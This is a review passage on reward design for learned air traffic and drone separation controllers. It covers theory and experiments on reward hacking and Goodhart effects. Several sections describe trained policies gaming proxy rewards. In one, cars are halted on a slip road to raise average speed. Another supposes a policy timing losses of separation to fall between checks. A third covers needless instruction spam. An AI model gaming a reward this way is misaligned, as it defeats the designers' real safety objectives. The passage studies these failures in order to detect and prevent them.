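A policy trained among copies of itself may come to depend on their cooperation. Brittain and colleagues tested SACD-A, their air-taxi system, in a fleet of 100 aircraft, some of which did not carry it. The unequipped aircraft kept to their planned speeds and altitudes regardless of nearby traffic. When at least 95% of aircraft carried SACD-A, the risk ratio for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) was 0.05. When 75% or fewer were equipped, the older D2MAV-A did better than SACD-A. Brittain and colleagues suggest that D2MAV-A may adapt better to unequipped aircraft.

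Some loss of protection is unavoidable, because no system can help two aircraft that both lack it. Let p be the share of aircraft that are equipped, R₂ the risk ratio for pairs in which both are equipped, and R₁ the ratio for pairs in which only one is. If NMACs would otherwise be spread evenly over all pairs, and equipped aircraft do not change the risk between unequipped ones, then

risk ratio = p²R₂ + 2p(1 − p)R₁ + (1 − p)²

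At 75% equipage, the last term alone is 0.0625, which is more than SACD-A's risk ratio at 95%. A rising risk ratio is therefore not evidence that a policy depends on cooperation. The change in ranking is better evidence, because the last term is the same for both systems. SACD-A does better than D2MAV-A when nearly all aircraft are equipped, so under these assumptions it must do worse in mixed pairs.

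The same formula limits how strong the dependence can be. For the risk ratio to be 0.05 at 95% equipage, R₁ can be at most 0.5, so SACD-A must prevent at least half of the NMACs in mixed pairs without help from the other aircraft.

In another of the team's tests, some aircraft carried the system but received no information about their neighbours, so, like unequipped aircraft, they could not give way. SACD-A nevertheless outperformed D2MAV-A, and its lead grew as more aircraft lost this information. The aircraft without it still followed the trained network, whereas unequipped ones followed a flight plan. SACD-A may therefore depend more on familiar behaviour from its neighbours than on their giving way.

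It is also unclear whether the reward is the cause. SACD-A and D2MAV-A use different learning algorithms, and SACD-A trained for 2.36 billion steps, compared with 256 million for D2MAV-A. The extra training among copies of itself could have made SACD-A more specialised. Testing the reward's effect would require training the same algorithm once with individual rewards and once with shared rewards, then varying the proportion of equipped aircraft.

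### Fleets with different policies

Competing companies are unlikely to share a network. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated two delivery companies with 10 drones each over Frisco, Texas, in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Each company trained its own policy, which could change only a drone's speed, and each drone had its own reward. The main term was a penalty of 1 for coming within 100 metres of another drone, which the paper defines as an NMAC. Much smaller penalties applied out to 500 metres. The team also tested a fixed, rule-based policy. In some tests company A had faster drones with longer-range sensors, and in others both companies had these drones.

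| Policies of companies A and B | Drones | NMACs per episode within a company | NMACs per episode between companies | Mission time, A and B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | Different | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.9 and 7.1 |
| Learned and learned | Different | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7.2 and 8.9 |
| Learned and rules | Different | 0.001 | 0.005 | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Rules and rules | Same | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.1 and 5.1 |
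| Learned and learned | Same | 0.04 | 0.26 | 7.4 and 7.5 |
| Learned and rules | Same | 0.01 | 0.13 | 5.5 and 5.0 |

Replacing both sets of rules with learned policies cut NMACs within a company by more than 80%, but cut those between companies by only 40% when the companies flew different drones and 13% when they flew the same drones. This fits the idea that drones coordinate best with copies of their own network. But the route layout could also explain the difference. Each route belonged to one company and every merging point joined routes from both, so the two kinds of encounter were not equally difficult.

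A learned policy was safest when it flew alongside the rule-based one. Drones therefore do not need identical networks to interact safely, at least when the other drones also avoid traffic and follow rules that stay fixed during training. When two policies learn at the same time, each has to adapt to a neighbour whose behaviour keeps changing.

Sharifi and colleagues suspect that the remaining NMACs in dense traffic arise when one drone's manoeuvre confuses others or delays their reactions. Such effects are hard to prevent in their design because each drone observes only the drones that will reach the next merging point or crossing before it does. A drone in A's position has no information about C behind it, so it could not learn to brake differently when C is close, even with a shared reward.

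They also found that the company with better drones finished its deliveries sooner, and they describe this as bias against the weaker fleet. But the gap was about as large when both companies used fixed rules, so faster drones probably explain most of it.

The average reward was higher for two learned policies than for a learned policy paired with rules. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the mixed pairing was safer but less efficient, because the rules adjusted speed inefficiently. But the mixed pairing had shorter mission times for both companies, whether or not their drones were the same. The reward was therefore higher for the combination that was slower and had more NMACs.

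## When optimising a proxy lowers the true objective

A designer who judged the drone policies of Sharifi and colleagues by average reward would have picked the slower pairing, which also had more near mid-air collisions. General research on reinforcement learning defines this problem and explains how training can lead to it. The proofs cover idealised decision problems, and the best-known experiments simulate road traffic, insulin doses and epidemics. These results show how a distance reward could go wrong but do not measure how often that happens in air traffic.

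### Two policies ranked in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Write J for the expected return of a policy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

J(A) < J(B) under the proxy, and J(A) > J(B) under the true reward

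If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

Brittain and Wei's 2019 reward formula, which is based on distance to the nearest aircraft, is hackable because it can give a higher return to a policy with a greater collision risk. For example, policy A makes a jet follow another for 15 minutes, 5 nautical miles behind and at the same speed. Policy B sends the jet across the other's route at a right angle, with both flying at 450 knots, and they pass half a mile apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, A scores −3.97, and B scores about −3.27 if one of the 12-second checks falls at the closest point. B therefore has the higher return, although its jets would have collided if the later one had reached the crossing point 5.7 seconds sooner, while A keeps them 5 nautical miles apart throughout.

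Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it rank two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no two cleaning plans are ranked in the opposite order from their true value. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. The omission is harmless in the first case because the missing room is worth no more than either room that counts. A distance reward leaves out closing speed and the number of nearby aircraft, which can easily matter more than an extra mile of distance.

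When policies can choose their actions at random, a proxy that omits part of the true reward is generally hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two sets of weights produce different rankings, some small shift in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that shift. The result holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

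With a finite list of policies, a designer can usually find an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues required only that two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. If the list contains just two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any proxy that distinguishes them must agree with that ranking or reverse it. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' frequencies, plotted as points, do not all lie on one line.

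The 2026 paper also extends the theory to policies that exploit errors in a model of the world. It gives a similar impossibility result for these policies, but no matching guarantee for finite lists. Exploiting model errors is also a problem for learned air traffic controllers, because they train in simulators whose pilots and aircraft behave more simply than real ones.

These theorems do not prove that any particular proxy will fail in use. One wrongly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". By their definition, almost every reward used in practice is hackable, including those that have produced safe systems.

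### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal, and several can operate at once.

The simplest case is regressional Goodhart, in which the measure equals the goal plus random error. Suppose a team trains 50 controllers and keeps the one with the best test score. Part of its lead over the average controller comes from skill and part from luck in getting easy test traffic. If skill and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, on average only half of the lead will remain in new traffic. The winner is still likely to be better than a typical controller, so the team gains less than the test score suggested but is no worse off.

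Selection can do harm if the errors are sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A distance formula can contain large errors. For example, SACD-A's reward, as printed, gives a perfect score to an air taxi 300 feet directly below another.

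In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into situations unlike those where the measure worked. Sometimes the measure was a simplification that was accurate only in ordinary cases. En-route controllers normally keep jets at least 5 miles apart, so their records contain little evidence about what happens when jets spend long periods 3.1 miles apart. The 2019 formula still gives the two distances almost the same score, and a policy trained on it could keep many aircraft at 3.1 miles.

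In other cases the system itself starts to work differently. In light traffic, an aircraft that turns away from its nearest neighbour enters empty airspace, but in dense traffic the same turn may take it towards a third aircraft and start a secondary conflict. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

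Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a correlation without understanding its cause. Light traffic both keeps aircraft farther apart and makes near collisions rarer. A controller can also increase the distance between aircraft by making them zigzag through a busy sector, but the sector stays busy, so safety may not improve by as much as the correlation suggests. The most direct version is metric manipulation, which changes only the measurement. For example, a policy could improve its score by timing its losses of separation to fall between the 12-second checks.

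Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who encouraged people to breed cobras by paying for dead ones. In air traffic control, this could happen if an authority judged a facility by its number of separation errors and let the facility's managers decide which events counted as errors.

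### Misclassified errors at Dallas/Fort Worth

Managers at the radar facility serving Dallas/Fort Worth airport understated their count of "operational errors", which was the FAA's term for losses of separation caused by a controller. Investigators could not establish why they did so. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2005), in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, found that for seven years supervisors had closed suspected errors based on the controller's account, without replaying the radar recordings. The facility reported two errors in roughly the first half of 2004 and 36 in the second half, after supervisors began to replay the recordings.

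The Office of Inspector General's second *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers were now investigating suspected errors but had misclassified 62 events as pilot mistakes or as non-events. Of these, 52 were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. Managers had often used a radar sensor that showed legal separation instead of the one that had supplied the controller's display. The facility's three sensors could differ by as much as 300 feet.

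The investigators concluded that the misclassification was intentional. A whistleblower had blamed a scheme that gave controllers time off for error-free quarters, and the facility had won an FAA award that used the error count as one criterion. But the 2008 investigation found no evidence that the FAA's performance-related pay had contributed, and it could not identify a specific motive. The case shows that a count of separation errors can stop reflecting how many occur, but it does not show that pressure to lower the count was the cause.

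The problem was also unusual. The Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) examined 372 events at other facilities and found only three misclassified errors. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the FAA was introducing a way for controllers to report their own mistakes without risk of penalty, which reduces the incentive to hide them.

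### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Training on a flawed proxy often improves the true objective at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why further training can then make it worse.

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for every combination of situation and action. Each number records how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later occasions discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its combination.

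If each list is a point in space, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The corners are policies that never choose at random. Each reward defines the direction in this space that raises its return fastest. The proxy and the true reward usually have different directions, and the angle between them measures the mismatch. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

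Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the steepest path up the proxy. Starting inside the polytope, the path runs straight in the proxy's direction, and the true return also rises as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, no policy can go further in that direction, so training continues along the face. This new direction may point away from the true reward, in which case the true return starts to fall. After each later turn, the proxy return rises less over the same distance, and the true return is more likely to fall.

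An invented example shows the sequence. It counts the steps each flight spends at a permitted 5 miles from the nearest aircraft and the steps it spends in loss of separation. The 2019 formula scores each permitted step −0.075 and each step in loss of separation −1. Suppose that the true objective scores them −0.01 and −1, and that all other steps score zero. The angle between the two rewards is then only 3.7 degrees.

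Suppose also that the airspace is crowded. A policy can reduce permitted steps to 30 without any loss of separation, but to reach the minimum of 10, it must accept one step in loss of separation.

| Stage of training | Steps at 5 miles | Steps in loss of separation | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 4 | −7.00 | −4.40 |
| Reaches the first face | 39.7 | 0 | −2.98 | −0.40 |
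| Reaches a corner | 30 | 0 | −2.25 | −0.30 |
| Highest proxy return | 10 | 1 | −1.75 | −1.10 |

Training first removes the losses of separation and then shortens the time near other aircraft. Both changes raise the proxy and true returns. After the corner, training can raise the proxy return further only by exchanging 20 permitted steps for one step in loss of separation. Each exchange raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.8. A small angle between the two rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the proxy return will raise the true return, because the result also depends on which trade-offs the traffic allows.

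Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such reversals are in many small artificial problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true one, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They then increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell.

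That figure is not the probability that a distance reward will fail, because engineers do not choose rewards at random and airspace is not a small grid. To show that a published controller had been trained past the peak of the true objective, someone would need to measure that objective at several points during training. Brittain and Wei's 20,000 training episodes might have ended well before any reversal, or there might have been no reversal at all, however long training continued.

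### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues turn the geometry into a rule for ending training early. The designers first choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

Distance here is between points in the polytope, and the length of a reward is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If progress is slower than this limit, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall, so the rule stops optimisation as a precaution. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but its formal statement gives it as above.

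In the example, the three stretches of training gain 1.003, 0.075 and 0.025 per unit of distance. With θ at the correct 3.7 degrees, the limit is 0.065, so training stops at the corner, where the true return is highest. If the designers cautiously assumed 5 degrees, the limit would be 0.087 and training would stop one stretch too soon, with a true return of −0.40 instead of −0.30. If they assumed 1 degree, the limit would be 0.0175 and training would continue to the bottom row of the table.

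In the artificial problems, where the angle was known, the rule prevented every reversal. It also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a reversal is essential. That is true of air traffic control, but the rule is hard to apply there. With three speed instructions and only 100 distinct situations, the polytope could have as many as 3¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so a program would have to approximate the geometry. The designers would also need a defensible upper limit on the angle between distance and collision risk. Expert ratings or simulated risk estimates could help them set this limit, but setting it too low would remove the protection against reversals.

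### Merging cars, epidemics and insulin

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed proxies on four simulated tasks. They trained neural networks on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the resulting policies on the true reward. For five proxies, larger networks had a lower true reward. For four of those five, the reward fell abruptly at a particular network size.

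| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with network size | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near the merging point | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
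| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Video game | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The merging task is the closest to air traffic control. A learned policy controls the acceleration of a few cars joining a motorway, while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward depends on average commuting time, and the proxy depends on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Because the motorway held far more cars than the slip road, average speed went up, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys and average commuting time rose sharply.

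A controller of air taxis could do something similar by making one aircraft hover short of a busy merging point. This would increase the distances between all the other aircraft and raise a reward averaged over the fleet.

In the epidemic task, the policy adjusted social distancing rules each day in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. The proxy covered public health and the economy, and the true reward also included political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before many infections were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward fell because early restrictions might be unpopular. Some governments would consider low intensive-care use and low average restrictions a good outcome, so this failure depends heavily on how the researchers defined the true reward.

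The blood glucose task has the same difficulty. The policy chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the additional insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A later study of the same simulator treated health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. Both choices are reasonable, and a policy that fails under one may do well under the other.

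Longer training and finer control also lowered the true reward. In the video game, the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did not fail as network size increased. But when Pan and colleagues trained one network on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell, as in the geometric account. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. For learned air traffic controllers, this suggests that a distance reward that works with three speed instructions needs new tests once the policy can also turn, climb or hover.

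Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 simulated runs, both early in training and at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was negative in only one of the four settings they tested, the merging task with average speed as the proxy. In other settings the true reward fell even though the correlation stayed positive.

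These networks were small and the results are several years old. They show that a better optimiser can do worse on the true objective, and that testing a weaker one may give no warning. They do not show whether a distance reward has a threshold beyond which better optimisation reduces safety, or where that threshold would be. The researchers deliberately built all nine proxies to be wrong, and four of them caused no fall in the true objective as the networks grew.

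### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who cannot measure the true objective may still have a policy they know behaves acceptably. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's choices with those of such a policy and treat large differences as suspicious. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which guessing would do half the time. In the epidemic task, one detector scored 88% and another 45%. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, the same two scored 71% and 53%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

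*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted policy. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. For separation, the trusted policy could be the behaviour of experienced controllers. Distance to the nearest aircraft is probably a correlated proxy there, since closer encounters in ordinary traffic tend to be riskier. A distance-trained policy would count as hacking its reward only if it were worse overall than those controllers, a far more demanding test than finding one wrongly ranked pair.

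Under this definition, a policy that stays close enough to the trusted one comes with a guarantee. If both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something that the trusted one rarely does.

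Suppose that aircraft spend 1% of their time between 3 and 3.5 miles from a neighbour under the trusted policy and 10% under the new one, with the rest of their time divided in the same proportions as before. Then χ² is 0.82. If r is 0.8, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. A proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of about 0.2. If aircraft spent only 0.1% of their time at those distances under the trusted policy, χ² would be 9.8 and the proxy gain would need to exceed 1.88. If the trusted policy never put aircraft at those distances, the formula would guarantee nothing.

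A common alternative, used in training language models, penalises KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' choices of action differ. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to expect it to work less well. First, KL divergence grows slowly for rare events. In the example, going from 1% to 0.1% multiplies χ² by 12 but KL divergence by only 2.5. Second, small differences in action can add up. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each dose looked similar to the trusted policy but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a controller that told one aircraft to slow down slightly more often could end up with a very different queue.

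They tested both penalties on the tasks from Pan and colleagues, with health as the true reward in the glucose task. To estimate χ², they trained a second network to tell the new policy's situations and actions from those of the trusted policy, and lowered the reward where that network could easily tell them apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Values closer to zero are better.

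| Training method | Merging traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave very bad results in all three tasks, and in traffic the result was 25 times as bad as the trusted policy's. Training with the χ² penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and the policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. The KL penalty worked well in traffic but brought almost no improvement in the epidemic task and none in the glucose task.

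These figures are favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which can only be found by measuring the true reward. The method can also be unstable. One variant, with a KL penalty on situations alone, had a good median in traffic but a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, which it describes as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The paper corrects a flawed proxy instead of restraining the policy, and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. In air traffic control, the value of this guarantee would depend on the reference policy. If that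 policy kept aircraft safely apart only in light traffic, a new policy could match its average true reward and still be unsafe in a busy sector.

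## What trained controllers did on other measures

If a proxy reward failed, the trained controller's return would rise while an independent measure of collision risk got worse. Published tests rarely report both quantities, but a few, all run in simulators, report enough to look for this pattern.

A poor safety result alone does not establish a proxy failure. Too little training, or a difference between the training and test traffic, can also make a policy unsafe. In those cases the policy's return is usually low too, so the reward correctly reflects the poor safety.

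### Three network depths trained on one reward

Aziz and Wei trained neural networks with one, two and three layers on the same reward, which combines speed, time to a predicted conflict and distance to the nearest intruder. They trained each design three times, each from a different random starting point. The training sector had two routes, usually crossing, inside a circle with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. Up to 20 aircraft flew along the routes, each with a desired speed between 60 and 120 knots.

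They then tested the finished networks over 1,000 episodes and measured near mid-air collisions (NMACs), time in loss of separation, and the share of time that aircraft flew within 10 knots of their desired speed.

| Layers | Final training return | NMACs per episode | Seconds in loss of separation per episode | Time near desired speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83.1 | 0.002 | 678 | 69.8% |
| Two | 78.8 | 0.001 | 1,153 | 65.2% |
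| Three | 75.1 | 0.037 | 966 | 72.0% |

The two-layer network had the fewest NMACs but spent the longest in loss of separation. Slow flight may be part of the reason. Two aircraft on a collision course at right angles are within 5 nautical miles of each other for about 3.9 minutes if both fly at 110 knots, and about 7.1 minutes if both fly at 60 knots. Slowing down gives the controller more time to prevent an NMAC but prolongs any loss of separation.

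The NMAC rates for the two shallower networks come from very few events. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with 3,000 episodes in each of four sectors, with every NMAC counted once for each aircraft involved. If so, the one-layer network had 13 NMACs in 12,000 episodes, the two-layer network 3, and the three-layer network about 220. One bad training run out of three could explain the difference between 13 and 3, and one could also have produced many of the 220. Aziz and Wei do not report the runs separately, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

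For every network, the standard deviation of time in loss of separation was more than twice the average, so a minority of episodes contributed much of the total. The results also depended heavily on the sector.

| Sector | Seconds in loss of separation: one, two and three layers | NMACs per episode: one, two and three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training sector | 1,016; 1,874; 899 | 0.005; 0.001; 0.040 |
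| Three routes merging | 30; 273; 713 | 0.001; 0.001; 0.025 |
| Three routes merging, then an intersection | 97; 462; 599 | 0.000; 0.000; 0.073 |
| Random routes | 1,569; 2,002; 1,654 | 0.003; 0.000; 0.009 |
| Average of the three new sectors | 565; 913; 989 | 0.001; 0.000; 0.036 |

The overall averages include the training sector. In the three new sectors alone, the three-layer network had both the most NMACs and the longest time in loss of separation. The apparent trade-off between the two measures therefore comes from the training sector and the random routes, and does not appear in either sector with merging routes.

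Some of the time in loss of separation was probably unavoidable. Aircraft entered between 60 and 1,200 seconds apart, and an aircraft flying at 110 knots takes 164 seconds to cover 5 nautical miles. If consecutive aircraft took the same route, about 9% of them would have lost separation on entry, before the policy could act.

Some of the random route layouts were impossible to fly safely unless every aircraft hovered, so Aziz and Wei let the simulator end an aircraft's flight if it was in loss of separation and could slow to a stop. This rule removed aircraft that might otherwise have stayed too close to others or had an NMAC, so the figures for the random-route sector probably understate the danger. The paper does not report how many flights ended this way.

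Removing aircraft after an NMAC also shortens their time in loss of separation, but this effect is too small to explain why the three-layer network spent less time in loss of separation than the two-layer one. Even if every NMAC had removed 1,000 seconds, the three-layer average would have fallen by only about 18 seconds, and the gap between the two networks is 187 seconds.

### Whether the deepest network over-optimised speed

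Aziz and Wei offer two explanations for the three-layer network's weaker safety. Deeper networks have more parameters and may have needed more than the 200 training updates they received. They may also "over-optimize the dense speed reward" and underweight the conflict penalties.

On these figures, the three-layer network did worse on both the proxy and safety. It had the lowest return, at 75.1 against 83.1 for the one-layer network, whereas a network that exploited the reward as a whole would have a higher return. The second explanation resembles a proxy failure, and the three-layer network did fly closest to the desired speeds, but speed is only one part of the reward. The results fit unfinished training, or a network that learned one part of the reward at the expense of another.

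The training returns are not conclusive, however, because they include the network's own forecast of later rewards, which may lag behind its actual performance. In the training sector, the three-layer network kept aircraft near the desired speed more often than the one-layer network (75.6% of the time against 73.6%) and spent less time in loss of separation. Its extra NMACs were too rare to explain the 8-point gap in returns, since at 100 points each they would lower the average aircraft's return by less than half a point.

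The three-layer network may therefore have earned a higher return in that sector than its training curve suggests. If so, it would be a candidate for proxy failure, with a higher return and more NMACs. Calculating the actual return over the test episodes, with separate totals for speed and safety, would show whether it did.

The results for the one-layer and two-layer networks also hint at proxy failure. The one-layer network had a higher return but slightly more NMACs. The evidence is weak because the difference is only about ten NMACs, and the one-layer network spent less time in loss of separation.

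### Adversaries, silent aircraft and new speed limits

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tried to make a learned controller fail. They used adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program searches for situations in which the controller fails. Brittain and Wei had published the controller's design in 2019, when it brought an average of 29.99 of 30 aircraft through a sector without a loss of separation.

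In the stress tests, 30 Airbus A320s flew along two routes with one intersection. The testing program controlled the speed of one, two or five of them, and the controller handled the rest. Guo and colleagues counted the aircraft that failed in each episode, apparently those that came within 3 nautical miles of another. For comparison, they repeated the tests with adversary aircraft that chose their speeds at random.

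| Adversarial aircraft | Failed aircraft, trained adversaries | Failed aircraft, random adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Two | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Five | 5.30 | 5.20 |

The two figures for failed aircraft, 0.01 and 2.02, are not directly comparable. The earlier tests used a different aircraft type and route layout, and Guo and colleagues give no result for their own sector with ordinary traffic at its usual speed limits.

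Most of the failures also involved the adversary. With one trained adversary, conflicts between it and a controlled aircraft accounted for 1.84 of the 2.02 failures per episode. The adversary's flight ends at its first conflict, so it can normally account for at most two failed aircraft per episode. If the count includes both aircraft, the trained adversary succeeded in about 92% of episodes and the random one in about 52%. The paper does not estimate how many of these conflicts a perfect controller could have avoided by changing speed alone.

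The remaining 0.18 failures were between aircraft that both followed the controller. With a random adversary, the figure was 0.17. One aircraft behaving unusually could therefore disturb the others, even when its actions were random.

Aircraft that had lost communication received no information about other traffic and held their speed. They caused more failures than a single adversary. With ten of them and one trained adversary, 8.09 aircraft failed per episode, including 5.48 in conflicts between an aircraft without communication and one the controller was directing. This fits SACD-A's weaker results in fleets with many unequipped air taxis.

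Guo and colleagues then returned control of every aircraft to the controller and searched for the speed limits that caused the most failures. Changing the minimum speed produced up to 1.60 failed aircraft per episode, compared with at most 1.00 when searching at random. Changing both limits produced up to 5.40, compared with 2.60 at random, and combining a new minimum speed with adversarial aircraft produced up to 7.00, compared with 4.80.

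These are the worst results from each search, so they probably include some bad luck. All six are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each is an average over only five or ten episodes. The new speed limits may also have made the task harder for any controller. Two aircraft can open a gap of one nautical mile in 19 seconds at the original limits of 156 and 346 knots, but need three minutes at the narrowest limits in the search, 280 and 300 knots. The paper does not report which limits produced the 5.40 failures.

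### A fragile policy and a tester with the same blind spots

These failures are evidence that the policy was fragile, not that its reward was misleading. The stress tests apparently counted the same event that the 2019 formula penalises most, so the policy also did badly by its own reward. It had learned to score well in one kind of traffic but not in another. A better safety formula might not help a policy that had never encountered an uncooperative aircraft in training.

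The tests could not have revealed many of the dangers that a distance reward leaves out, because the testing program's reward was also based on distance. The program earned 1 point when the nearest aircraft was within 3 nautical miles, a smaller amount between 3 and 10, and nothing beyond that. Its flight ended at the first conflict. It earned no more for a near collision than for a pass at 2.9 miles, and nothing extra for finding fast approaches or aircraft with no escape route.

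The testing program's reward may also have encouraged it to delay conflicts. Guo and colleagues do not give the coefficients for the range between 3 and 10 miles. If they mirror the 2019 formula, an adversary earns 0.0845 per step for staying 3.1 miles from another aircraft. Twelve such steps earn slightly more than the conflict that would end its flight. An adversary could collect both rewards by waiting and then closing in, so this incentive would postpone conflicts more than prevent them. It could still prevent some if the target left the sector first.

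An independent test would reward the adversary for raising the estimated probability of an NMAC. The adversary could then find positions that score well under the controller's reward but leave little room for a late instruction or a slow pilot response.

### Needless turns, spirals and wrong exits

Trained controllers have also behaved badly in ways that counting losses of separation does not capture. In the clearest case, Carvell and colleagues trained a policy to steer two aircraft along their routes. At each step, the reward depended only on how close the aircraft were to the centre of the route, with bonuses at the end for leaving correctly and staying inside the sector. The policy issued an average of 113 instructions in 30 minutes, often alternating between left and right turns.

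Carvell and colleagues then added a penalty for frequent instructions and a bonus for issuing fewer than 30 per aircraft, and the average fell to 14.5. Merging repeated small turns into single instructions halved it to 7.2. Changing the reward largely removed the unwanted behaviour, which is good evidence that the original reward caused it. The policy had gained small improvements in position by using more of pilots' attention and radio time, which the original reward did not include. This is a proxy failure, but it affected workload and not collision risk.

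The needless instructions returned when the policy also had to keep the aircraft apart. Despite the penalty, it issued 81.2 instructions per episode, or one every 22 seconds for only two aircraft, and it lost separation in one of 100 episodes. Another policy, which could choose turns of up to 90 degrees, issued 126.3 and lost separation in nine, so here the policy with more needless instructions was also less safe. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference to the second policy's larger choice of instructions, which is harder to learn in the same training time.

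Mollinga and van Hoof trained two networks. At normal traffic density, the better one had a median of zero crashes, but only 75.5% of aircraft left at the right height, heading and speed. A designer who looked only at crashes would not have known that about a quarter of aircraft failed to do this.

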